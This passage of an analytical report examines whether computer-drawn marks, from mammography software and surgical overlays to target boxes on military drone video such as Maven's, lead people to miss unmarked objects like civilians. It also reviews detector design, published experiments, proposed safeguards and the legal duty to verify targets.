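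| Biopsied | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged cases with the viewer and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the rate without the viewer, they would have found about 36 in the first group, so the tag might have led them to miss around 16 cancers. That is far fewer than the roughly 260 additional cancers implied by the overall gain. The difference between the two rates is only borderline significant.

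The rest of the table gives reason to doubt that the tag made radiologists overlook cancers. If they had stopped looking carefully, they should have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more. The gap appeared only at biopsy, after further tests. The women in the two groups may also have differed, since radiologists used the viewer more often for cases the software considered normal. Radiologists read tagged cases faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for cases the software left unclassified, but many tagged cases were probably easier. Counting interval cancers among the tagged women would be a better test.

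Overall detection has risen in large trials, but none of these results establishes that readers miss unmarked cancers more often in routine screening. The clear evidence that they do comes from a test with ten readers, in which the software made an unusually high share of errors. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that American clinics widely adopted older marking software before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit.

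### Marks from the start or after an unaided reading

One way to keep marks from affecting a radiologist's search is to hide them until the radiologist has read the image alone. The same could be done with boxes on weapon video. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has required this order, and discusses researchers' doubts about it. Radiologists who know that help is coming may not look properly the first time.

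Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked 52 people who were not radiologists to search synthetic images for clusters of tiny bright specks, which can be a sign of breast cancer. When people knew that the software would mark the image afterwards, they covered less of it in their first look than when they had no software (p < .001). With the software, they were better at finding the targets it marked and did not miss significantly more of the targets it didn't mark (p = .38).

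The German study used this order for its alerts, though the "normal" tag was visible in the list of cases. If a radiologist judged a case normal and the software considered it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 of the 2,233 cases where this happened, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer. They accounted for 12 percent of all the cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Such alerts help only with cancers that the software detects, so radiologists still have to find the others themselves.

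Judging an image before seeing the software's advice seems to give radiologists little protection when that advice is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study that Filippo Pesapane led in Milan, in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the software's recommendations by one step on a standard scale of suspicion. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36 percent) when they saw it first, and changed a correct judgment to match it in 61 of 180 (34 percent) when they saw it after forming their own opinion.

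If the readings were independent, the confidence interval for that two-point difference would run from about 8 points in favor of seeing the advice first to 12 points in favor of looking first. The two counts also measure different things, because the first includes mistakes that radiologists would have made without the software, while the second includes only judgments that had initially been right. The benefit of looking first may therefore be even smaller than two points. Pesapane still recommends it in his advice on training, as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

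However, the Milan study tested whether people accept a wrong recommendation, not whether they overlook something unmarked. An unaided first search could still help people notice unmarked findings, because no part of the image is marked yet. The ideal experiment would randomly assign radiologists to see marks from the start, after an unaided reading, or not at all, and would report misses separately for cancers that the software fails to mark. The experiment with synthetic images comes closest, but it did not include marks from the start.

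Warnings are another option. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) found that a mild warning about the software had little effect, but telling people outright not to use the marks reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong. When cancers were rarer, the strong warning reduced only false alarms. People who received it still did worse when the marks were wrong.

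A hospital can also hide the marks from the radiologist and use the software as an independent second reader. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that this caught significantly more cancers without reducing specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The marks can't distract a radiologist who never sees them, but someone still has to resolve disagreements between the radiologist and the software.

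### Surgeons guided by an overlay

Surgeons sometimes see guidance drawn over live video, which resembles a head-up display more than a mark on an X-ray does. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (2013), by Dixon and colleagues (a different Dixon from the gauge experiment), 32 surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target inside a model cadaver. Fifteen had an augmented-reality overlay outlining structures such as the arteries and optic nerves, and the other 17 had the ordinary video. The experimenters had left a screw in view and arranged for the optic nerve to hang into the sinus, a dangerous complication.

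Surgeons with the overlay steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed the screw and none noticed the nerve. Of the 17 with the ordinary picture, seven noticed the screw, seven noticed the nerve, and 12 noticed at least one of the two. So 93 percent missed both with the overlay, compared with 29 percent without it. The sample was small, but the effect was large, with a confidence interval of about 31 to 81 points for the 64-point difference.

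Hults and colleagues point out that noticing one object could have led a surgeon to look for others. Only four of the 32 said yes when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the higher counts came from more specific questions. But both groups answered the same questions, so the wording can't easily explain the difference between them. The table compares the experiment with three later ones that the review describes.

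| Experiment | Display | People who noticed the object |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 2013 (screw or nerve) | Ordinary picture | 12 of 17 |
| | Overlay | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, 2014 (screw) | Guidance on a second monitor | 15 of 25 |
| | Overlay | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus (surgical clip) | No guidance | 9 of 10 |
| | Guidance on a separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| | Three types of overlay combined | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett (swab) | No overlay | 7 of 24 |
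| | Two types of overlay combined | 12 of 49 |

The 2014 experiment is the fairest test of putting guidance over the picture because it gave both groups the same information. The overlay group did worse at noticing the screw, but an exact test of these counts gives a p-value of about .09, and almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. In the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, people using guidance on a separate screen had about as many misses as those using overlays. Even with an overlay that appeared only on demand, only four of ten people noticed the clip. As with the "highway in the sky", much of the harm seems to come from following guidance, wherever it appears.

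The experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues is the main evidence against an effect of overlays. In it, 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab at the edge of the picture. They noticed the swab about equally often with and without an overlay, and about 90 percent of each group noticed a suture in the center. The confidence interval for the swab includes an increase in misses of up to about 27 percentage points with an overlay, so a moderate effect is possible, but one as large as the effect found in 2013 is unlikely.

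Mental load made people in the same experiment less likely to notice the swab. Only three of 39 noticed it while counting the movements of two instruments, compared with 16 of 34 who simply watched. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suggest that earlier overlays did harm because surgeons had extra work, such as keeping the tracked instruments in view of a camera. The video's viewers also had no use for the overlay, since they weren't steering anything.

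## How target boxes are drawn on weapon system video

In the surgical experiments, the software took the positions of the arteries and nerves from outlines that people had drawn on scans beforehand. Software that marks people and vehicles on live video has to detect them automatically, many times a second.

### From a picture to a box

The main component is a detector, a program trained on thousands of images in which people drew boxes around objects and labeled them. A video is a series of still pictures called frames, often 30 a second. In each frame, the detector proposes boxes around areas that might contain something it has learned to recognize. It gives each box a class, such as "truck" or "person", and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the contents fit that class. Boxes with a score of 0.7 may be right much more or less than 70 percent of the time, so developers have to test how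 often a given score is right.

The detector may process a much coarser image than the one the operator sees, because smaller images need less computing. In *Camera Control & AI Detection System*, a small published project, the camera records video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the detector receives a copy of only 320 by 320. If the copy covers the same view, a person 30 pixels wide in the recording is five pixels wide in the copy, so an operator might see the person clearly when the detector has very little detail to use.

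The software then discards every proposal whose score is below a chosen threshold. Detectors often propose several boxes for one object, so the next step is to merge boxes that overlap. The usual measure is:

overlap = (area covered by both boxes) / (area covered by at least one of them)

If two boxes of the same class overlap by more than a set limit, often about 0.5, the software keeps the one with the higher score and deletes the other. For example, two squares 100 pixels wide, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, an overlap of 0.67. The software keeps only one box, which is correct if both were guesses about the same truck.

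However, merging can also delete the box around a real person. Suppose two people stand close together and the detector gives them boxes of equal height, each 40 pixels wide and offset only horizontally, by 10 pixels. The overlap is 30/50, or 0.6, so one person loses their box. Some newer detectors learn to propose a single box for each object and don't need merging.

Finally, a tracker carries the boxes from frame to frame. It predicts each object's next position and looks for a new box nearby. If it finds none, it can keep the old box moving for a while. At 30 frames per second, a tracker that drops a box after five frames without a match keeps it for only a sixth of a second. A longer limit can let the tracker follow a vehicle behind some trees, but the box may drift over empty ground or jump to a different vehicle.

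Many trackers also wait for several detections in a row before they show a box. Without this wait, a detector that drew one false box in every hundred frames would flash 18 false boxes a minute at 30 frames per second. The wait removes most of these flashes, but it can also hide a person who is in view only briefly.

The boxes may then become part of the video. Intel's *Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Blueprint*, a reference design for drone software, outputs a stream with the boxes already drawn on it, which any ordinary video player can show. An operator would need the original video to see the scene without boxes.

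### What the threshold changes

Suppose a drone video shows 100 people and vehicles of the kinds the detector has learned. The numbers in the table are invented, but real detectors show the same general pattern.

| Threshold | Real objects with a box | Real objects without a box | False boxes | Share of boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 8 | 138 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 85 | 15 | 57 | 60% |
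| 0.6 | 72 | 28 | 18 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 52 | 2 | 96% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 removes 81 false boxes and leaves seven more objects unboxed, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 removes 16 false boxes and leaves 24 more objects unboxed. Even with a threshold of zero, the detector would miss any object for which it had proposed no box.

At 0.8, almost every box is right, so the software looks reliable, but more than half of the objects have no box. An operator can check a false box by looking at it, but nothing on the screen prompts them to check an object without one. Operators could therefore easily place the most trust in the display at settings where it misses the most objects.

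The share of boxes that are right also depends on how many real objects are in the scene, so a single accuracy figure means little without a description of the scene. Suppose the same detector, with its threshold still at 0.6, is used on a scene with ten real objects instead of 100. It would box about seven of them and might still draw 18 false boxes, so only 28 percent of its boxes would be right, compared with 80 percent before.

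### Missed objects and unlisted classes

The detector can miss an object and leave it unboxed even though its class is on the list. The object may be too small, partly hidden or blurred, or its score may fall just below the threshold. Some of these misses are close to random, so the box may appear a few frames later or when the drone comes closer. Others persist, especially when the scene differs from the training images. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers using the US military's Maven software describe how its detection got worse as the weather changed.

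The other possibility is that the object's class was never on the detector's list. VisDrone, a public collection of drone images often used to train and test detectors, has two classes for people and eight for vehicles, from bicycles to buses. A detector trained only on these classes cannot identify a child, a red cross on an ambulance or a person surrendering. It might label the child "pedestrian" and the ambulance "van", which would leave out the most important fact about each. If the list contains only military vehicles, the detector has no class for the child and draws no box.

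If a detector's list has no class that fits a child, it leaves every child unboxed, not just a random 10 percent of them, in every frame and on every drone that runs the same software. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the detector produces no score for children.

Alert lists tend to contain the objects users want to find. Knogin, a company that sells software for analyzing military video, says its product can raise an immediate alert for "high-value targets". The default classes it names are air defense systems, command vehicles, electronic warfare equipment and self-propelled artillery. Customers can change the list, but someone has to think to add any class of object whose presence should stop an attack.

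Adding such a class may also be hard, because people have to label many examples and drone video of someone surrendering is presumably scarce. Surrender can be a sequence of actions, such as dropping a weapon and then walking forward with raised hands, which a detector that processes one frame at a time may not recognize. A medical emblem on an armband may cover only a few pixels.

Newer models can look for objects that a user describes in words, so the list of objects no longer has to be fixed during training. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the US agency that analyzes satellite images and maps, says generative AI will help the agency discover new types of objects. This would make it easier to search for an ambulance, but a user would still have to ask for one.

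### What Maven shows and who decides

The best-documented system is Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its main software, the Maven Smart System, combines video with satellite images, maps and other data. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, potential targets in live drone or satellite video appear in a yellow box. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that every Marine Corps command can now use the software.

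Maven can also mark things that should not be attacked. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, describes a map with yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. The blue outlines for buildings presumably come from records of known sites. An ambulance on the road or a newly opened clinic might have no outline, so an operator could wrongly assume it is safe to strike.

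People make the decisions, at least formally. Analysts review the software's labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the weapons that could reach it, and order the strike. In Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript of a demonstration, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, turns a detection into an entry in the targeting process with three mouse clicks.

This kind of review can catch false boxes much more easily than missing ones, because the analyst accepts or rejects only what the software has detected. Someone has to notice an unmarked person in the video, and a busy analyst may have little time to look.

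Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour, and that one Army corps has run its targeting with about 20 people. Split equally among 20 people, that rate would give each person 72 seconds per decision. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the speed of the process is eroding people's ability to check the information behind it.

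Without boxes, some video might not be watched at all. CSIS notes that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Boxes cannot make anyone less likely to notice an unmarked object in video that nobody would have watched. They can also reveal things that observers have overlooked. Kraus describes a live raid in which Maven's software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

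Correctly detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside, so a correct detection can still contribute to a terrible mistake. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm laborers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

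### How often Maven is wrong

Published accuracy figures for Maven are old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. Kraus, however, reports that more than half of early detections were wrong.

Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.2 puts a box on 92 percent of the real objects, but 60 percent of the boxes are false. The figures may also come from different places, since the product in the first trials went to the Middle East and Kraus describes drone video from Somalia.

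In the later tests that Bloomberg reported, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its training images emphasized deserts, and it was less successful in other terrain.

These figures don't show how well analysts would do with Maven's help. If both figures are shares of objects found, and an analyst accepts every correct box, the analyst would have to find 60 percent of the objects Maven missed to match the 84 percent that analysts found alone (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84). That could be difficult if those objects are the hardest to see, or if the boxes draw attention away from them.

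Current error rates would be more useful, but neither NGA nor CSIS gives any in its description of Maven. NGA says only that it has worked to make its models "meet or exceed" human performance. According to MeriTalk, NGA has created a standard "model card", a form for documenting a model, and has accredited two models, one of them in Maven. Researchers also cannot infer error rates from strike results, because the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms have aided remains classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

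### Small drones that search for a squad

US soldiers who fly small drones typically have to watch the video themselves, often for long periods. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes Army research on software that would do much of the searching for them. In an exercise in California, a drone launched itself, flew to an area, searched it, and reported the targets it detected without further human involvement. The detections appeared in a map application on a device that soldiers already carry.

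Soldiers still choose which detected targets to nominate for attack. A squad leader who tried the system liked having that choice and called the system "a game changer". The Army had not fielded it as of August 2025. Lafontaine does not report its rates of misses or false alarms.

A display like this may cause omissions for a reason other than tunneling. Soldiers who see only a map with icons for detected targets cannot notice an unmarked child, however attentive they are, because the child is not on their screen. They would have a chance to notice the child if they kept the live video open next to the map.

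The U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* says that software that scans for mines will let soldiers concentrate on the wider scene. That is plausible when the search is exhausting, but in the nuclear-device experiment, cues that helped with only part of the search reduced people's attention to everything else.

### Soldier headsets and weapon sights

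The Army's IVAS headset was supposed to display navigation data, the positions of friendly and enemy forces, and the picture from the soldier's weapon sight. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reports that the Army canceled the latest version's operational assessment, which was due in April 2025, and does not intend to field any version. DOT&E plans to report on the replacement, Soldier Borne Mission Command, in future years.

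Anduril and Rivet are developing competing headsets for that program, and the Army might choose between them in 2028. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) describes changes Anduril made to its design after supplying headsets for testing. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that the redesign widens the horizontal field of view by almost 70 percent and that tests of hundreds of prototypes are due to begin in early 2027. A wider view should make it easier to notice objects away from a cue, but it also leaves more room for symbols.

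Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reports that Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier giving orders to an AI agent, which then commands the drones and robots. A soldier working this way might see little of each drone's camera feed and would depend on the agent to alert them to anything unexpected.

In 2019, the Army began issuing a simpler display, a night-vision goggle that can show the weapon sight's picture inside the normal view, as Army Times described in 2020. The soldier can look at either view or both and still decides what to shoot. Army officials said early tests showed better marksmanship, but that result doesn't show whether soldiers notice people they aren't aiming at.

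In the same article, Chloe Callahan-Flintoft, an Army scientist who contributed to the seven recommendations on target highlighting, said that staying on task while still noticing unexpected events is a problem for soldiers.

The Pentagon also wants aided target recognition for the weapons that troops, vehicles and ships use against small drones. Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones* says the software should identify threats faster than a person can and tell them apart from birds. A box around one drone could distract the shooter from a second, although there may be little else to notice in an empty sky.

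### Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target

Ukraine uses attack drones that can steer themselves during the last part of a flight. The pilot selects a vehicle or other target on the video from the drone's camera. The software then follows that part of the picture and steers toward it, so the attack can continue even if jamming or a hill blocks the radio signal.

Unlike with Maven, a person picks the target before the software takes over. Some designs may use a detector to suggest targets, but the lock can work without a list of object classes because a tracker can follow any patch of the picture the pilot selects. The box then marks what the drone is following and is no evidence that the object is a legitimate target.

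The main risk from the software is that the lock shifts to another object, for example when two vehicles pass each other or smoke hides the target. A published hit rate would not measure this risk by itself, since a drone can also miss because of wind or a mechanical fault. A more useful figure would be how often the drone followed an object the pilot had not chosen.

The pilot may also fail to notice a person who walks into the picture after the lock, because the box marks where the drone is heading. A pilot who does notice can call off the attack if the radio link still works and the design allows it. Once the link is gone, nobody can call it off, and the software will not stop for that person unless its developers have programmed it to recognize people and turn away.

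## How well the experiments match the task of watching weapon video

An operator watching weapon video usually sees a narrow picture on an ordinary screen and has to turn the camera to see anything else. Few experiments on target cues have used a picture like that. The closest match comes from the US Army's C5ISR Center.

### Searching an infrared picture

Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, asked 30 soldiers to search a simulated infrared picture for the one person holding a rifle, and analyzed data from 29 of them. The people in the scene stood in an arc 60 degrees wide on flat, empty ground. The soldiers used realistic hand grips to turn the sensor, which showed 8 degrees of the scene at a time, or 2.7 degrees when zoomed in. They had 60 seconds for each search.

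On most trials, one symbol showed the target's direction on a ring and another appeared above the target in the picture. The cue was either exact or off by 1, 3 or 5 degrees, and the soldiers knew it would not always work perfectly. The table gives average search times in seconds, calculated from the published differences between conditions and the average for each range.

| Range | No cue | Exact cue | Off by 1° | Off by 3° | Off by 5° |
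|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 14.6 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Intermediate | 28.8 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 18.3 |
| Distant | 38.6 | 17.4 | 20.5 | 25.2 | 25.7 |

Even the least accurate cue saved time at every range. At the longest range, soldiers succeeded within the time limit on 71 percent of trials without a cue and on 94 to 99 percent with one. Without a cue, success at that range fell from 93 percent when people stood 20 meters apart to 39 percent when they stood half a meter apart, which put about 2,100 people in the arc.

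The success rates are weak evidence of whether soldiers picked the right person. Graybeal and colleagues counted a response as correct if it fell within 1.35 degrees to the left or right of the target, because the grips were hard to control precisely. In the most crowded distant scene, about 94 people stood inside that band, and a soldier who picked an unarmed person among them would have received the same score as one who picked the gunman.

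The inaccurate cues do provide some evidence about tunneling. The picture was 8 degrees wide, so if a soldier centered it on a cue that was off by 5 degrees, the target would have been one degree beyond the edge. Soldiers still found 94.5 percent of distant targets with these cues, so they did not stay fixed on the place the cue marked. But they were looking for the object the cue was supposed to mark, and when they didn't see it, they knew to keep looking. An operator whose cue led to a real target would have no such prompt to look for a child standing somewhere else.

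The experiment could not test that situation, because each scene contained one target and no uncued object that mattered more. Adding an unmarked, high-priority person to some scenes would be a simple change. The search would also have to continue after the soldier designated the gunman, or the result would have the same ambiguity as the nuclear-device experiment.

### Boxes on radar images

Two smaller experiments put actual boxes on a screen. In See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, 12 people looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 radar images from a fighter aircraft. Two similar vehicles were always nearby. Everyone searched the images once with four boxes and once without any. On a third of the images, all four boxes were on background features, leaving the launcher unmarked.

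People located the launcher on 79 percent of images both with and without boxes, but they were more confident with boxes (4.4 versus 4.1 on a six-point scale). When no vehicle had a box, they located it on 71 percent of images. The eight-point difference could reflect tunneling or the difficulty of the images, because the unaided figure comes from all 180 images, which may have differed in difficulty. On open ground, people found the unboxed launcher every time, compared with 95 percent of the time without boxes. Beside a line of trees, they found it 61 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent without boxes. A fair test would compare the same 60 images with and without their boxes.

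The other experiment used experts. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each radar image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and red rectangles surrounded the objects that the software had identified as targets. The analysts knew what share of the rectangles marked real targets. They also searched mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles.

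| Rectangles that were right | Targets marked, with and without rectangles | Other objects marked, with and without rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% and 58% | 27% and 18% |
| 50% | 69% and 69% | 23% and 24% |
| 33% | 52% and 66% | 21% and 26% |

With mostly correct rectangles, the analysts marked more targets and more other objects, and with mostly wrong ones they marked fewer of both. Setter and colleagues conclude that the rectangles changed how readily analysts called something a target, but not how well they could tell targets from other objects. The gain in the top row may be partly due to chance, since the analysts did unusually badly on those images without rectangles.

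The drop in the bottom row matters more for weapon video. Experts missed 48 percent of the targets when the rectangles were poor and 34 percent when there were none. They may have distrusted correct rectangles or overlooked targets outside the rectangles. Setter and colleagues combined the results for targets inside and outside the rectangles, so we cannot tell which happened.

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, studied what soldiers infer from a cue. Twenty-eight soldiers detected and identified simulated people in an immersive virtual environment by day and by night. The detection system helped them detect people, especially at night. The soldiers were also better at telling friend from enemy when the person had a cue, which is not evidence of tunneling.

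In some conditions, the aid was more likely to detect enemies than friends, or the reverse, so a mark gave some information about identity. If an aid marks 90 percent of enemies and 60 percent of friends, and the two groups are equally common, a marked person is an enemy 60 percent of the time and an unmarked person is an enemy 20 percent of the time. The soldiers adjusted their judgments of marked people in the right direction, but by less than the ideal amount. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about any such bias that is known. On weapon video, that would help operators judge the people they had noticed, but not notice more people.

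### How the conditions differ

The next table compares typical cue and overlay experiments with the task of watching weapon video. "More" and "fewer" refer to how often an operator would miss an important unmarked object.

| Condition | Typical experiment | Weapon video | Likely effect on misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Often see-through, real or simulated | Usually a video screen | Fewer | Moderate |
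| Width of view | A wide scene that people can look around | A narrow picture aimed at a suspected target | Fewer inside the picture, more outside it | Weak inside, strong outside |
| Rarity of the unmarked object | From once per session to most trials | From almost never to constantly, depending on the place | More when rare | Strong for misses in general, mixed for the harm from cues |
| Time limit | None, or up to a minute | From seconds to hours | More when short | Weak |
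| Training | Students, soldiers, pilots or doctors | Trained operators | Slightly fewer at best | Moderate |
| Number of viewers | One | One, or a crew with analysts | Fewer with more viewers | Weak |
| Whether people know what to look for | Often named or pictured in advance | Often only a general category, such as civilians | More | Moderate |

The most reassuring difference between the experiments and watching weapon video is the type of display. In the second nuclear-device experiment, cues did less harm on a hand-held display than on a helmet display. But marks and overlays have also made people miss things on ordinary screens, so a video screen probably reduces the problem without removing it.

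A narrow camera view changes the problem more fundamentally, because the operator cannot notice anything outside it. At the start of each search in the infrared experiment, the picture covered 8 degrees of the 60-degree arc. A soldier who turned straight to a target 15 degrees to one side would have seen 23 degrees of the arc by the time the target was centered. The other 37 degrees would never have appeared on the screen. An accurate cue makes it more likely that part of the scene will go unseen, because the operator does not need to sweep the camera back and forth. Changing how the boxes look would not help the operator notice people there.

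An unmarked person in the picture is never far from the box marking the target. If the spotlight account of attention is right, this closeness should help the viewer notice the person, but the experiments haven't settled whether that holds for boxes on video.

People miss rare things much more often, but it is less clear that rarity makes a display more harmful. In the pooled flight studies, the "highway in the sky" raised misses by about the same amount for first events as for all events. Head-up displays used during landings, however, did harm only when events were completely unexpected. Rarity also depends on where the operator is looking. A civilian may be unexpected beside a desert launch site but not in a town, where the danger is more that one person goes unnoticed among many.

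Time pressure should make an operator more likely to stop after checking the boxed target, but there is little direct evidence. See and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Kibbe and Weisgerber in which people had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to identify a ship with an aid's help. The time available did not affect their accuracy, but each image showed a single ship, so there was nothing to search for.

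Very long watches could be as harmful as very short ones. The soldiers in the infrared experiment worked for about two hours, with breaks and a target on every trial, but an operator may watch an empty road for much longer. Monfort and colleagues note that many combat operations involve long periods with little enemy contact, and that even highly motivated soldiers will eventually lose concentration. A box that appears after three quiet hours could bring a tired operator's attention back, but only to what is inside the box.

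Training gives limited protection. Soldiers and civilians missed the nuclear device at similar rates, in a small sample, and experienced breast-screening readers missed many more cancers when the software had failed to mark them. But these experts knew the images and had no special training in searching around a mark. *Effects of cues on target search behavior* (2015) attributes how people scan a cued display to a strategic choice to focus on suspected areas. If that is right, instruction and practice could change how operators search, because a habit is easier to retrain than an involuntary capture of attention.

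People also find it harder to notice something when they don't know what it will look like. Most of the radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. But even after studying pictures of the explosive devices, Warden's searchers missed many of them. Weapon crews know that they have to look for civilians, but they may not have a clear picture of a medical armband, or of a man trying to surrender to a drone. A good test of this difference would show operators the same unmarked object, with and without boxes on other objects, after describing it to only half of the operators.

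### An unaided look and an off switch

The simplest safeguard is to have the operator search the picture before any boxes appear. The medical evidence for this order is mixed, partly because people may search less carefully when they know that help is coming. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* also offers little support for it. People searched simulated baggage with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time and displayed its answer as text. They performed similarly across three experiments that varied, among other things, when the answer appeared.

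The results came closest to a model in which a person defers to the aid half the time. Under that model, someone who judges 80 percent of images correctly without the aid would judge 86.5 percent correctly with it, which is worse than always following the aid. But the aid did not mark a location, so the experiment tested how people use advice and could not show whether a mark keeps them from looking elsewhere.

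In video, the scene can also change after the unaided look. A person may walk out of a building ten seconds later, when the boxes are already on. A single look at the start would work best for a parked vehicle that the operator has been watching for some time. For anything else, the operator would need another look without boxes shortly before an attack, and apparently nobody has tested whether that helps.

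An operator who can switch the boxes off can look at the video without them, unless the software has already drawn them into the only available video. In the Scud experiment, people could switch the boxes on and off as often as they liked, and they still did worst when none of the boxes was on a vehicle. A switch is therefore not enough to prevent mistakes. Everyone had the switch, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done even worse without it.

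Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, tested a similar choice with 140 people who searched X-ray images of luggage for prohibited items. People given cues to an item's exact location did clearly better than others. Letting people choose between an exact cue, a general alert and no cue did not help. The experiment did not include a more important item that the software never marked, so it provides little evidence about tunneling.

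Operators will also use an off switch only if they suspect they are missing something, and someone who is tunneling has no such suspicion. Software could instead hide the boxes for a few seconds before it lets the operator confirm a target. The operator might keep staring at the vehicle during those seconds, so the procedure would need to include a task, such as reporting everyone visible within a certain distance of it.

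### A second viewer without boxes

A second person who watches the same video without boxes cannot be distracted by them. How much this helps depends on whether the two viewers miss the same things. As a rough illustration, the miss rates in the nuclear-device experiment were 47 percent with a cue and 28 percent without one.

| Team | Both miss, if their misses are unrelated | Both miss, if their misses overlap as much as possible |
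|---|---|---|
| Two viewers with boxes | 22% | 47% |
| One viewer with boxes and one without | 13% | 28% |

The mixed team does better in both cases, but the right-hand column is a reason for caution. Two people probably miss many of the same objects, because some objects are hard to see. Both may also pay less attention if each assumes the other is watching carefully. The second viewer must be free to search the whole picture and able to interrupt an attack in time.

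Support for this safeguard is indirect, since it comes from the simulations of breast screening with an independent software reader and the proposal that one airline pilot keep looking outside, not from tests of two people watching weapon video. The staffing cost could also be considerable, particularly if the organization bought the software so that fewer people could watch more video.

### Tests with planted civilians

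Before accepting a system, a military could show operators recorded video in which some civilians have no box, and compare how often they miss those civilians with and without boxes on other objects. This would measure how large the problem is on the display the operators will use, which no published experiment can do. Unlike the other safeguards, it would not prevent any misses by itself.

If an experimenter deletes the detector's box from around a civilian in a clear video, the unmarked civilian is still easy to see. The people a real detector misses are often harder for the operator to find too. A realistic test would use people the detector actually missed, along with people and objects it was never trained to detect.

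The test also has to be large enough. If operators notice all of 30 planted civilians, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The upper limit is roughly:

highest plausible miss rate = 3 / (number of planted civilians), when operators miss none

Measuring the harm from boxes takes many more observations. If operators miss about 20 percent of the civilians, a test would need around 490 observations with boxes and 490 without to estimate the difference to within five percentage points. Forty operators would be enough if each watched about 12 clips with boxes and 12 without, mixed in with many clips that contain no planted civilian. By the end, the operators would be expecting civilians, so the first one shown to each operator should be analyzed separately.

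Airport screeners already take similar tests repeatedly on the job. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice them. Inserting fictional civilians into live weapon video would be dangerous, because operators could mistake a real civilian for a test. Inserting them into recorded video during regular training would avoid that danger.

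### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians nearby. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

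An object that an operator misses can affect each of these duties. A red cross on the boxed vehicle would change what the target is, and a child beside the vehicle would change the expected harm. Tunneling most threatens the duty to cancel, because a danger that nobody notices may never "become apparent" to the person who could stop the attack.

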